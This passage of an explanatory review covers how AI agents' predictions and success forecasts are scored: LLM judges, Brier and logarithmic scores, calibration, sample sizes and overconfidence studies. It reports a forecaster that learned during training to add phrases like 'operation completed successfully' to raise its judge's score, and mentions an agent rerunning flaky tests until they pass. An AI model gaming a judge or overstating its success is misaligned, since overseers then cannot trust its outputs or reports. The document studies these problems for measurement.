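Zuo and colleagues had three judges, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, score the same models' predictions against the real output. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, but Gemini consistently gave the highest scores and GPT-5.2 the lowest. Any of the three would therefore do for deciding which of two agents predicts better, but an absolute figure, such as 78% of predictions correct, depends much more on the choice of judge.

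Agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right, because they could share the same mistakes. Zuo and colleagues chose GPT-5.2 because it was best at distinguishing real output from simulated output. This shows that it notices small differences, but not that it knows which ones make a prediction false. To find the error rate, people would have to settle a random sample of the same predictions without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the judge accepts a share $s$ of the predictions that came true and a share $f$ of those that didn't, a true accuracy of $p$ appears as

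$$q = sp + f(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

If a lenient judge marks 98% of true predictions and 30% of false ones as correct, an agent whose real accuracy is 59% will score 70%.

The forecaster can also influence the judge. During training, Zuo and colleagues' model learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores without improving its predictions. In response, the researchers showed the judge only the predicted output, required exact matches where possible and based part of the reward on checks by a program.

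The judge may still have favoured the style that training rewarded. On text-based tasks, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model ranked first when the judge scored it (58.1 points, against 56.8 for GPT-5.4). When programs checked specific properties of its output, it scored 63.6%, behind GPT-5.4 (70.1%) and two Claude models. The programs tested narrower skills, such as reproducing errors and keeping track of earlier changes, so the lower ranking could also mean that the model is weaker at those skills.

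A judge may also be biased if it uses the same model as the forecaster. Kim and Kang found that models tend to rate their own wrong answers higher than another model's. The judge may also share the misconception behind a wrong prediction, although seeing the actual output should help. In *Frontier Autolab*, Ghosh (2026) had language models run a simulated company through several decades of technological change, and in every run the same model made the decisions and judged them. He lists this as a source of distortion, but he didn't test a different judge, so we can't tell from the study how large the effect was.

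Zuo and colleagues used judges from three companies to score models from all three. The rankings barely differed between judges, so any favouritism towards a judge's own model family was too weak to change them much. However, no model judged its own predictions, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model would favour those.

Ghosh recommends using a judge from a different model family, having people rate a sample, and calculating totals with a program. In one of his runs, the judge's overall scores were on average 3.7 points (out of 100) lower than its own subscores implied. It is therefore safer to ask a judge narrow questions, such as whether the stored date matches the form, and have a program combine the answers into a verdict.

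### When the agent decides what to predict

Zuo and colleagues also scored predictions that an agent made without being asked. In June 2026, they reported training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict what an agent's tools would return. They then ran the model as an agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and looked for turns in which it explicitly predicted the environment's response in its reasoning. They counted a prediction as correct if its meaning was consistent with the real response. Accuracy was 69.9% before the training and 78.3% after it.

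In one task, the agent had to set up a mail server so that messages to a certain address reached a mailing-list program. The server rejected the address as an unknown user. Before training, the agent predicted that changing the routing would be enough because the server would choose a route before checking the recipient. That prediction was wrong, and the agent tried related settings until it ran out of time. After training, it predicted that the server would reject the address before looking at the routing. It added the address to the list of known recipients, and the task succeeded.

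This measure lets researchers avoid disturbing the agent with questions. But accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of turns with a prediction, and the agent decides on which turns to predict. Training could therefore raise accuracy just by changing which turns the agent picks. In the following invented example, the agent is right on 90% of easy turns and 40% of hard ones, both before and after training.

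| | Predictions on easy turns | Predictions on hard turns | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 300 | 200 | 270 + 80 = 350 | 70% |
| After training | 380 | 120 | 342 + 48 = 390 | 78% |

The agent is no better at predicting either kind of turn, but its accuracy rises by about as much as Zuo and colleagues report. The trained model could instead have made more predictions on hard turns, in which case 8.4 points would understate its improvement. The two models also took different actions and so faced different situations.

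Reporting the share of turns with a prediction would help readers interpret the accuracy. If an agent predicts on half of its turns and is right on 78% of those, its accuracy over all turns could be anywhere from 39% to 89%, depending on how it would have done on the rest. The number of predictions also affects the precision of the comparison between models. With 200 independent predictions from each model, the standard error of the 8.4-point difference would be 4.4 points, and with 2,000 it would be 1.4.

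Someone also has to decide what counts as an explicit prediction. "This should fix it" might or might not qualify, and an agent can revise its prediction before it acts. Zuo and colleagues examined 129 reasoning traces from their simulator and found that the model wrote "Wait!" and reconsidered an average of 10.4 times per trace. A sensible rule is to count only the last prediction before the action.

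A better comparison would have both models predict outcomes at the same saved turns, chosen without regard to what either model would predict. Li and colleagues did something similar. They ran an agent in the real environment on 64 tasks from each benchmark and required each system to predict the result of every action. After each step, they added the real result to the history, so one wrong prediction couldn't cause errors in the next.

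### Easy predictions

An agent can achieve high accuracy by predicting things that almost always happen. If 95 of 100 commands finish without an error, always predicting "no error" is right 95% of the time. An agent with 94% accuracy does worse than this rule, and one with 97% makes two fewer mistakes per 100 commands. The 78.3% in *Qwen-AgentWorld* would be easier to interpret alongside the score of a simple rule on the same turns.

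The right baseline depends on the environment. In a graphical interface, it could be that the screen stays the same. Zuo and colleagues removed turns with no effective change from their training data, because these teach a model to copy the previous screen whatever the action. They also gave little weight to turns where a tool mostly repeats its input. To find these, they compared the set of words in the action, $W_a$, with the set in the observation, $W_o$:

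$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|W_a \cap W_o|}{|W_a|}, \qquad \text{novelty} = \frac{|W_o \setminus W_a|}{|W_o|}.$$

The command "echo the build is done" prints "the build is done", so the overlap is 4/5 and the novelty is zero. Researchers could use the same numbers to report accuracy separately for turns that reveal something new. Output with high novelty can still be easy to predict, such as when an agent prints a long file it has already read.

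A prediction is also easy if the forecaster can look up the answer. Li and colleagues' system is allowed to query the real environment before it predicts, as long as it changes nothing. If the action is to open a document, the system could read the document first and then "predict" its contents. This is useful for planning, but it isn't a prediction made before seeing the answer.

### Random environments

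Some tests fail occasionally even when nobody has changed the code. If an agent gives such a test an 80% chance of passing and it fails, the predicted event is recorded as false, but the 80% may still be right, because a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

Researchers can often restore software to the same state and run the test again. If an agent's 80% estimate that the test will pass is right, the test should pass about 40 times in 50 independent runs, with a standard deviation of 2.8. Passing only 28 times would be strong evidence that the estimate was too high. When repetition isn't possible, researchers have to check calibration over many different predictions.

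An agent that predicted "the test will pass" could also cheat by rerunning the test until it passes. The registered event should therefore specify the first run or a fixed number of runs, such as "passes at least 8 times out of 10".

### Faulty execution

A prediction can also appear to fail because the agent didn't do what it had described. Suppose it predicts that halving a program's cache will bring memory use below 1 GB, but writes the new setting to a file that the program doesn't read. The cache stays the same size and memory use stays at 1.6 GB, so the prediction was not tested. If the agent had instead predicted that it would succeed in reducing memory use, the same mistake would make the prediction false, because the agent was also predicting that it would make the change correctly.

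People tend to look for mistakes in execution when a result disappoints them, and this can inflate measured accuracy. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions appear true and 40 appear false, and a quarter of the actions in each group were carried out wrongly. Removing all 25 affected predictions leaves 45 true out of 75, or 60%. Removing only the 10 that appear false leaves 60 true out of 90, or 67%. Someone who doesn't know the results should therefore check every action against its description.

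Kanke had a separate agent carry out each agent-proposed experiment without seeing the forecast, then deleted that agent's results and reran its evaluation code on a new machine. Of 415 experiments, 412 ran without error and produced a number. The rerun protects against invented results but would repeat any mistake in the code. Three language models therefore also judged, by majority vote, whether each experiment had followed its registration. They saw the results, which could have made them more likely to find fault with experiments that had surprising ones.

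### Untested conditions

Many predictions depend on a condition, such as "if the cache is full, requests will take more than two seconds". If the cache never fills, the prediction is neither a success nor a failure. A scoring program can easily count it as a success by mistake, because in formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. For example, the check "the cache was not full, or the request took more than two seconds" would give the agent credit for every request made while the cache had room.

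Counting untested predictions as successes or failures can greatly distort an agent's accuracy. Suppose an agent makes 200 conditional predictions, the condition occurs for 12 of them, and 10 of those come true. Counting the untested predictions as successes gives an accuracy of 99%, and counting them as failures gives 5%. The correct figure is 83%, which should be reported along with the small sample of 12 cases. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate verdict, "inconclusive", for tests where the condition was not observed or the outcome was missing or ambiguous.

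An untested prediction can easily pass as a correct one, as the mail server example shows. After its training, the model predicted that the server would reject the address if the agent changed only the routing. The agent then changed the list of recipients as well, so its success doesn't show what would have happened if it had changed only the routing. The server had already rejected the address with the new routing in place, which supports the prediction, but the model had that information when it made the prediction. Zuo and colleagues present the prediction as correct, and it probably was, but someone scoring it strictly would record it as not tested.

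## How to score predictions

Once researchers know the outcomes, they can combine them with the stated probabilities into a score. Different scores measure different things. To illustrate, suppose an agent gives five tasks a 0.9 chance of success, and three succeed. It gives five other tasks a 0.6 chance, and two succeed.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

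$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast for task $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Zero is the best possible score and 1 the worst. In the example, a forecast of 0.9 adds 0.01 for each success and 0.81 for each failure, and a forecast of 0.6 adds 0.16 or 0.36. The score is

$$B=\frac{3(0.01)+2(0.81)+2(0.16)+3(0.36)}{10}=0.305.$$

A forecaster who always answered 0.5 would score 0.25, because the squared difference is 0.25 whatever the outcome. The agent therefore did worse than someone who knew nothing about the tasks.

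Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that gave weather forecasters no reason to "hedge" by forecasting something other than what they expected. His version adds the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the score of today's version. Scores from different papers can be compared directly only if the papers use the same version.

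The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. To see why, suppose the agent believes the chance of success is $q$ but reports $p$. It expects a score of

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=p^2-2pq+q=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The report affects only $(p-q)^2$, which is zero when $p=q$ and positive otherwise, so any other report makes the expected score worse. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that the proof assumes the forecaster can't influence the event.

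Using the difference $|p-y|$ instead of its square would break this property. An agent that believes an outcome is 60% likely and reports probability $p$ would expect a score of $0.6-0.2p$. This is lowest at $p=1$, so the agent would do best by claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, showed the effect of improper scores on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure. Each forecast came from five simulations, whose results were too close together to reflect the real uncertainty. Four proper scores were best when the researchers widened the spread by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4. Two improper scores were best when they shrank it to a twentieth or less, even though the forecasts were already overconfident.

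### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big].$$

The logarithmic score is also proper. Lower is better in this form, but Gneiting and Raftery leave out the minus sign, so higher is better in theirs. The logarithmic score differs from the Brier score mainly in its penalty for a confident error.

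| Forecast for a task that then fails | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | Infinite |

The Brier score and the logarithmic score can rank forecasters differently. Suppose 95 of 100 commands succeed. An agent that always predicts a 99% chance of success gets a slightly better Brier score than one that always predicts 90% (0.049 against 0.050), but a worse logarithmic score (0.240 against 0.215).

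A single failure after a forecast of 100% success makes the average logarithmic score infinite, however good the other forecasts are. This matters for models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose completely certain forecasts were often wrong. Researchers can cap forecasts at, say, 99%, but they should choose the cap in advance because it determines the penalty for each of these errors.

In the example, the agent's logarithmic score is 0.869, while a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.693. Over ten tasks the difference adds up to 1.76, and $e^{1.76}\approx 5.8$, so the ten results were about 5.8 times as probable under the constant forecast as under the agent's forecasts.

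The choice of score depends on how people will use the forecasts. Someone might go ahead with an action only if its chance of success is above some threshold. As Gneiting and Raftery explain, the Brier score gives every threshold equal weight, while the logarithmic score gives a threshold $q$ a weight of $1/(q(1-q))$. Under the logarithmic score, a threshold of 99% therefore counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. This score suits an agent that is allowed to delete data when it is nearly certain a backup exists. The Brier score is more suitable when one bad forecast shouldn't dominate the result.

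### Splitting the Brier score

An agent can get a poor Brier score because its forecasts are badly calibrated, because they don't separate successes from failures, or because the tasks are hard to predict. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to separate these in 1973. Suppose the agent gives the forecast $P_k$ to $n_k$ tasks, of which $o_k$ succeed, and let $\bar o$ be the overall success rate. Then

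$$B=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\left(\frac{o_k}{n_k}-P_k\right)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\left(\frac{o_k}{n_k}-\bar o\right)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability measures how far the forecasts are from the actual success rates, so despite its name, a low value is good. In the example it is $\frac12(0.6-0.9)^2+\frac12(0.4-0.6)^2=0.065$. Resolution measures how far each group's success rate is from the overall rate, so a high value is good. The agent's resolution is only $\frac12(0.6-0.5)^2+\frac12(0.4-0.5)^2=0.01$. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes and is largest when half of the tasks succeed, as they do here, which gives $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is $0.065-0.01+0.25=0.305$.

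There is a simpler way to get the same numbers, according to Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. It takes three Brier scores:

- the agent's own forecasts (0.305)
- the same forecasts after replacing each with the success rate of its group, here 0.6 and 0.4 (0.24)
- the overall success rate for every task (0.25)

Reliability is the first value minus the second, and resolution is the third minus the second. The method works for other scores too. With the logarithmic score, the three values are 0.869, 0.673 and 0.693, so reliability is 0.196 and resolution is 0.020. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves that every proper score splits into a calibration part and a remainder.

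A skill score expresses the comparison with a simple forecast as a proportion:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{B}{B_{\text{ref}}}=1-\frac{0.305}{0.25}=-0.22.$$

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that matches the reference scores 0. The agent's skill score is negative because it lost more through miscalibration (0.065) than it gained by separating the tasks (0.01).

The reference forecast in a skill score is usually the base rate in the same data, which nobody knew in advance. Because the outcomes then change the reference as well as the agent's score, skill scores are generally improper. Murphy found, however, that the benefit of hedging becomes negligible with many forecasts. The base rate may also be too easy to beat. When Siegert scored forecasts of European summer temperatures, replacing the long-run average with a reference based on the previous year's temperature cut the measured resolution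 by 45%. For a coding agent, a stronger reference might be the success rate for each type of task, or a prediction that every test will give the same result as last time.

### Calibration error and ranking

Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and success rate, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\left|\frac{o_k}{n_k}-\bar P_k\right|,$$

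where $\bar P_k$ is the average forecast in group $k$. The agent was 30 points too high on one group and 20 on the other, so its calibration error is 0.25. Its overconfidence, the mean forecast minus the success rate, is also $0.75-0.50=0.25$, because both errors are in the same direction.

If an agent succeeds at half its tasks, always predicting a 0.5 chance of success gives a calibration error of zero but doesn't distinguish between tasks. Hoessly (2025) emphasises in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that a low Brier score doesn't guarantee good calibration. If 2% of commands crash and an agent always predicts a 10% chance of a crash, its expected Brier score is only 0.026, although its forecasts are five times the actual rate.

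When an agent uses many different probabilities, researchers have to sort them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and the choice of bins affects the calibration error. Suppose four of the five tasks at 0.6 had succeeded. With separate bins, the agent's predictions would be 30 points too high in one bin and 20 points too low in the other, for a calibration error of 0.25. With a single bin, the errors would mostly cancel, leaving $|0.75-0.70|=0.05$. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem with 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. With ten bins, the forecasts in the 20s and 30s look slightly too high and those in the 40s too low, but this pattern isn't visible with two bins.

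Very small bins cause the opposite problem because they pick up random variation. If a perfectly calibrated agent makes 100 forecasts of about 50% and researchers sort them into ten bins of ten, chance alone produces an average calibration error of about 0.12. With one bin of 100, it is about 0.04. Reports of calibration error therefore need to include the bin sizes. When forecasts are binned, the Brier decomposition replaces each one with its bin's average, so its terms may not add up to the original score, but Siegert's differences still do.

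Researchers often measure ranking alone with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The example has 25 such pairs. The success has the higher forecast in 9, the failure in 4, and they tie in 12, so AUROC is $(9+6)/25=0.60$, slightly better than the 0.50 expected from guessing. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, changing every 0.9 to 0.51 and every 0.6 to 0.50 would leave it at 0.60.

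### Correcting the forecasts

Recalibration means rescaling forecasts using past results, as Kaddour and colleagues did. In the example, replacing 0.9 with 0.6 and 0.6 with 0.4 lowers the Brier score from 0.305 to 0.24. *Calibeating* (2022) shows that no relabelling of this kind gives a lower Brier score than replacing each forecast with the frequency with which the event occurred when that forecast was given. The calibration error falls to zero, but AUROC stays at 0.60 because the forecasts keep the same order.

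Correcting the forecasts can still improve decisions. Suppose attempting a task that fails loses 4 points, and skipping one that would have succeeded loses 1. The best rule is then to attempt a task only when its chance of success is above $4/(4+1)=0.8$. Someone using the original forecasts would attempt the five tasks rated 0.9, two of which fail, and skip two that would have succeeded, losing $2\times4+2=10$ points. With the corrected forecasts, they would attempt nothing and miss five successes, losing 5 points.

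But this correction was tested on the same ten tasks used to make it, so the 0.24 is too optimistic. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* describes this as a general problem with decomposing a score computed from a sample. Suppose every task had a 50% chance of success and the agent's forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes. With two groups of five, random variation would still produce an average resolution of 0.025, more than the 0.01 in the example. On new tasks with the same 50% chance, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0.26 on average, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5. If an agent uses each number only once, every group contains one task, and replacing each forecast with its group's success rate gives a perfect score of zero.

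The usual solution is to fit the correction on one set of tasks and test it on another. Researchers can also fit a smooth curve instead of a separate value for every forecast. One that Silva Filho and colleagues recommend for overconfident forecasts is beta calibration:

$$c(s)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-a\ln s+b\ln(1-s)-d)},$$

where $s$ is the original forecast, $c(s)$ is the corrected one, and $a$, $b$ and $d$ are numbers fitted to past results. If $a=b=1$ and $d=0$, the forecast doesn't change. With $a=b=0.45$ and $d=-0.59$, the curve turns 0.9 into 0.6 and 0.6 into 0.4. It also turns 0.8, a number the agent hasn't used yet, into 0.51. A different model or type of task may need a different curve.

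### Intervals and distributions

For numeric forecasts, the simplest measure is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. Coverage doesn't penalize wide intervals, so an agent predicting how long ten tasks will take could get exactly 90% coverage by giving nine of them an interval from zero to a year and the tenth an interval from zero to one nanosecond.

The interval score adds one. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with a stated level of $1-\alpha$ and a true value of $x$, it is

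$$(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-x,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(x-u,0).$$

Lower scores are better. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a test suite will take between 2.5 and 7 minutes, so $\alpha=0.1$ and the penalty is 20 for each minute outside the interval. If the suite takes 4 minutes, the score is the interval's width, 4.5. If it takes 8 minutes, the score is $4.5+20=24.5$. An interval from 0 to 60 minutes would score 60 in both cases.

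An honest interval gets the best expected score. Raising the upper end by a second adds 1 second to the width but reduces the penalty by 20 seconds if the true value is higher, so it helps on average when the chance of a higher value is above 5%. The same is true of the lower end, so the best interval leaves a 5% chance on each side, which is the definition of a central 90% interval.

Gneiting and Raftery compared three kinds of 95% interval on 100,000 values from a simulated process whose uncertainty changed over time.

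| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the true uncertainty at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Identical at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Chosen for the smallest average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

Coverage can't distinguish between the intervals. The narrowest ones shrank to a single point when the process was most uncertain and so missed by a wide margin, which is why they were not the best.

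Wider intervals don't always increase coverage much. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model give 80% intervals for how changes to machine-learning programs would affect the programs' accuracy. In one experiment, the average width rose from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points when the model also read an explanation of the change. Coverage rose only from 59% to 61%, and the interval score worsened from 19.3 to 23.1.

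If the agent gives a full distribution, researchers can use the continuous ranked probability score. It adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as "under 3 minutes" and "under 4 minutes", so it penalizes a near miss less than a distant one. For a forecast of a single number, it equals the absolute error. A rough version averages the Brier scores for a few thresholds. Suppose an agent gives a 5% chance that a test suite takes under 2.5 minutes, 35% under 3.5, 80% under 5 and 95% under 7. The agent's average score is 0.04 if the suite takes 4 minutes, 0.19 if it takes 6 and 0.42 if it takes 8.

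Interval scores and absolute errors are in the same units as the forecast, so a few cases with large numbers can dominate an average. In another of Ning and colleagues' experiments, one of 24 tasks accounted for 37% of the total error. Dividing each error by the typical size of results on its task reduces this problem.

### How many tasks are enough

Ten tasks are too few to show that the example agent is overconfident. If its forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6 were exactly right, it would still succeed on five or fewer of the ten tasks about 6% of the time. With ten times as many independent tasks and the same proportions, the estimates would have these approximate 95% intervals:

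| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| Brier score | 0.305 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 |

One hundred tasks are enough to clearly detect overconfidence of this size, but barely enough to show that the forecasts are worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, or that the agent can tell successes from failures at all. Checking very high probabilities takes even more data. If an agent gives each of 100 tasks a 99% chance of success and all of them succeed, the true failure rate could still be 3%, because at that rate all 100 would succeed about 5% of the time.

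The scores of perfect forecasts also vary by chance. Hoessly simulated events whose true chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecasts equal to those chances had a median Brier score of 0.167, but with 300 events, the middle 95% of scores ran from 0.144 to 0.190. Adding random errors of up to 20 percentage points to the forecasts raised the median to 0.179, which is still within that range. Two forecasters are easier to compare when they predict the same events, because much of the variation cancels out when researchers take the difference between their scores on each event.

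These calculations assume that the forecasts are independent, but steps in one agent run usually aren't. If the agent installs the wrong version of a library at step 3, ten later predictions of "the test will pass" may all fail for that reason. With $m$ runs of $k$ steps each, and an average correlation of $\rho$ between the errors in a run, the effective number of independent forecasts is about

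$$\frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

Ten runs of 50 steps with a correlation of 0.2 give 500 forecasts but only about as much information as 46 independent ones.

Researchers can allow for this with a bootstrap. They draw whole runs at random from the data, with replacement, until they have as many as they started with, and then recalculate the score. They repeat this thousands of times, and the spread of the scores shows how uncertain the original score is. If the data include several runs of the same task, researchers should draw tasks first. For example, in an experiment on predicting molecular activity, Ning and colleagues drew the 12 prediction targets first, then the amounts of training data, and then the repetitions.

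### Scores from different task sets

A lower Brier score on one set of tasks doesn't show that an agent forecasts better than another agent did on a different set. A forecast that gives the true probability has an expected score of 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance, but 0.09 for one with a 10% chance. Differences in difficulty can easily affect the score more than differences in forecast quality. Hoessly shows that an error of 10 percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected score, while raising the true chance from 10% to 20% adds 0.07 even if the forecast is perfect. In his simulations, forecasts that were 10 points too high for one population had a median score of 0.064, while perfect forecasts for another had a median of 0.168.

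Gneiting and Raftery regard scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same situations. When agents predict their own success, their scores may not be comparable even on the same tasks, because their success rates can differ. An agent that completes 95% of the tasks can get a Brier score of 0.0475 by always stating its success rate, while one that completes 50% would get 0.25 by doing the same. Skill scores remove part of this difference, but agents still have less to discriminate between in a set of nearly identical tasks than in a mixed one. AUROC also depends on the mix of tasks. An agent could get a high value on a mixed set just by rating spelling corrections as more likely to succeed than major rewrites, without knowing which rewrites will work. Calculating AUROC separately for each type of task would reveal this.

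### What the scores can show about a world model

No single number covers everything researchers might want to know about an agent's world model.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does the agent expect too much success overall? | Mean forecast minus success rate |
| Do its probabilities match what happens? | Reliability or expected calibration error |
| Can it tell which actions will work? | AUROC or resolution |
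| Does it predict better than a simple rule? | Skill relative to that rule |
| Does it nearly rule out things that then happen? | Logarithmic score |
| Does it know how large a result will be, and how uncertain that is? | Interval score or continuous ranked probability score |

All these measures use only the stated forecasts and the outcomes, so they can't distinguish a wrong belief from a badly expressed one. If two agents each write "90%" for patches that work 60% of the time, they get the same scores, even if one believes 90% and the other has an accurate internal estimate of 60%. Recalibration would correct both agents equally well, so its success doesn't show which problem an agent had.

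An agent's stated probabilities can also discriminate poorly because they don't express what it expects. It might have different expectations for different patches but write "90%" for all of them. Its AUROC would then be 0.50, and recalibration couldn't raise it because the written numbers are identical. A proper score doesn't ensure that the numbers are sincere either. A forecaster that tries to improve its score does best by reporting honestly, but a language model that answers a single prompt may have no such aim. To find the cause of poor discrimination, researchers need other evidence, such as token probabilities or Yamin and colleagues' test of whether an agent's choices contain information that its stated probabilities leave out.

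## How well agents predict their own success

Before language models worked as agents, researchers tested whether the models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a 52-billion-parameter model answer trivia questions 30 times each. They then trained it to estimate, for each question, the share of its answers that would be correct. They called this estimate P(IK), for "probability that I know". On new trivia questions the AUROC was 0.86, so when a question the model usually got right was paired with one it usually got wrong, the first had the higher estimate about 86% of the time.

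The estimate, P(IK), came from an extra numerical output the researchers added to the network. They also tried training the model to write a percentage, but saw no major benefit in early experiments. P(IK) changed with the information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when the prompt included an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. But the ability to predict success only partly transferred from trivia to other tasks. AUROC was 0.69 for writing Python functions, and estimates for unfamiliar kinds of task were mostly too low. Adding Python functions and other tasks to the trivia training raised the AUROC for Python functions to 0.88.

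### Coding tasks before, during and after the work

Whole tasks are harder to forecast, because success can depend on dozens of steps and on what the agent learns along the way. Kaddour and colleagues extended P(IK) to such tasks with P(IS). They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that average 107 lines across four files, and had agents built on three models attempt them. For each attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. This second agent could read the code but not run it.

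Before the attempt, the estimator saw only the task and the repository. During the attempt, it saw the record so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch. The averages were as follows.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate at 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
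| Estimate at 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Estimate at 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Every model's estimates were too high at every stage, except Claude's at 75% of the steps. Each model's best Brier score (0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude) was still worse than the score it would have got by always predicting its actual success rate (0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, respectively).

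The estimates fell during the work in successful and failed runs alike, so the drop was mostly uninformative. Claude's estimates fell more in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points). Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first checkpoint and the second. Claude's average estimate then rose from 17% to 61% when the estimator saw a finished patch without the record of how the agent had produced it. Estimates seem to be low for unfinished work and high for a complete patch, whether or not the patch is correct.

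The agents' predictions separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it. AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences was significant. GPT's 95% interval before the work, for example, ran from 0.50 to 0.75. It is suggestive that all three models did better before the work, but the safer conclusion is that seeing the patch didn't clearly help.

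One task required the agent to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the agent started, the estimator gave it a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need to know the exact name of an option in Chromium, the software underneath. After seeing a plausible patch, the estimator gave it 82%, but the patch failed. The test result was still unknown when the estimate rose, so this isn't hindsight bias. The estimator had learned what the solution looked like, which is legitimate evidence, but gave it too much weight. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a coherent patch distracts the estimator from the difficulty of the task. On average, though, estimates rose after the patch only for GPT, by about 4 points, and fell for the other two models.

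Favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence either. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. All four averages were well above the actual success rates.

### Asking the estimator to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also had the estimator review finished work for edge cases, failure modes and gaps before giving a probability. In one task, a patch for the book catalogue Open Library added an identifier to the list of fields that a search fetches. The patch failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success, but the bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that a later function would leave the new field out of the response.

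The bug-finding prompt lowered expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But when estimates are far too high, lowering them improves calibration even if the estimator has found no bugs. To check for this, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for passing and failing patches.

| | Fall for patches that passed | Fall for patches that failed |
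|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

GPT lowered its estimates almost equally for good and bad patches, so the search made it more cautious without helping it identify the bad ones. Simply recalibrating its ordinary estimates, which cut the calibration error to 0.01, is a better way to make them more cautious. Kaddour and colleagues don't report testing the correction on separate tasks, so the error on new tasks would probably be larger. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for bad patches, which recalibration can't do, but neither difference was significant. The search also more than doubled the cost per patch, from $0.23 to $0.52.

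The prompt also made the models disagree more. Before starting work, all three gave the same verdict (above or below 50%) on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared verdicts were correct. After searching for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those verdicts were correct. Consulting a second or third model would therefore have done little to prevent overconfidence.

### Whether progress improves the prediction

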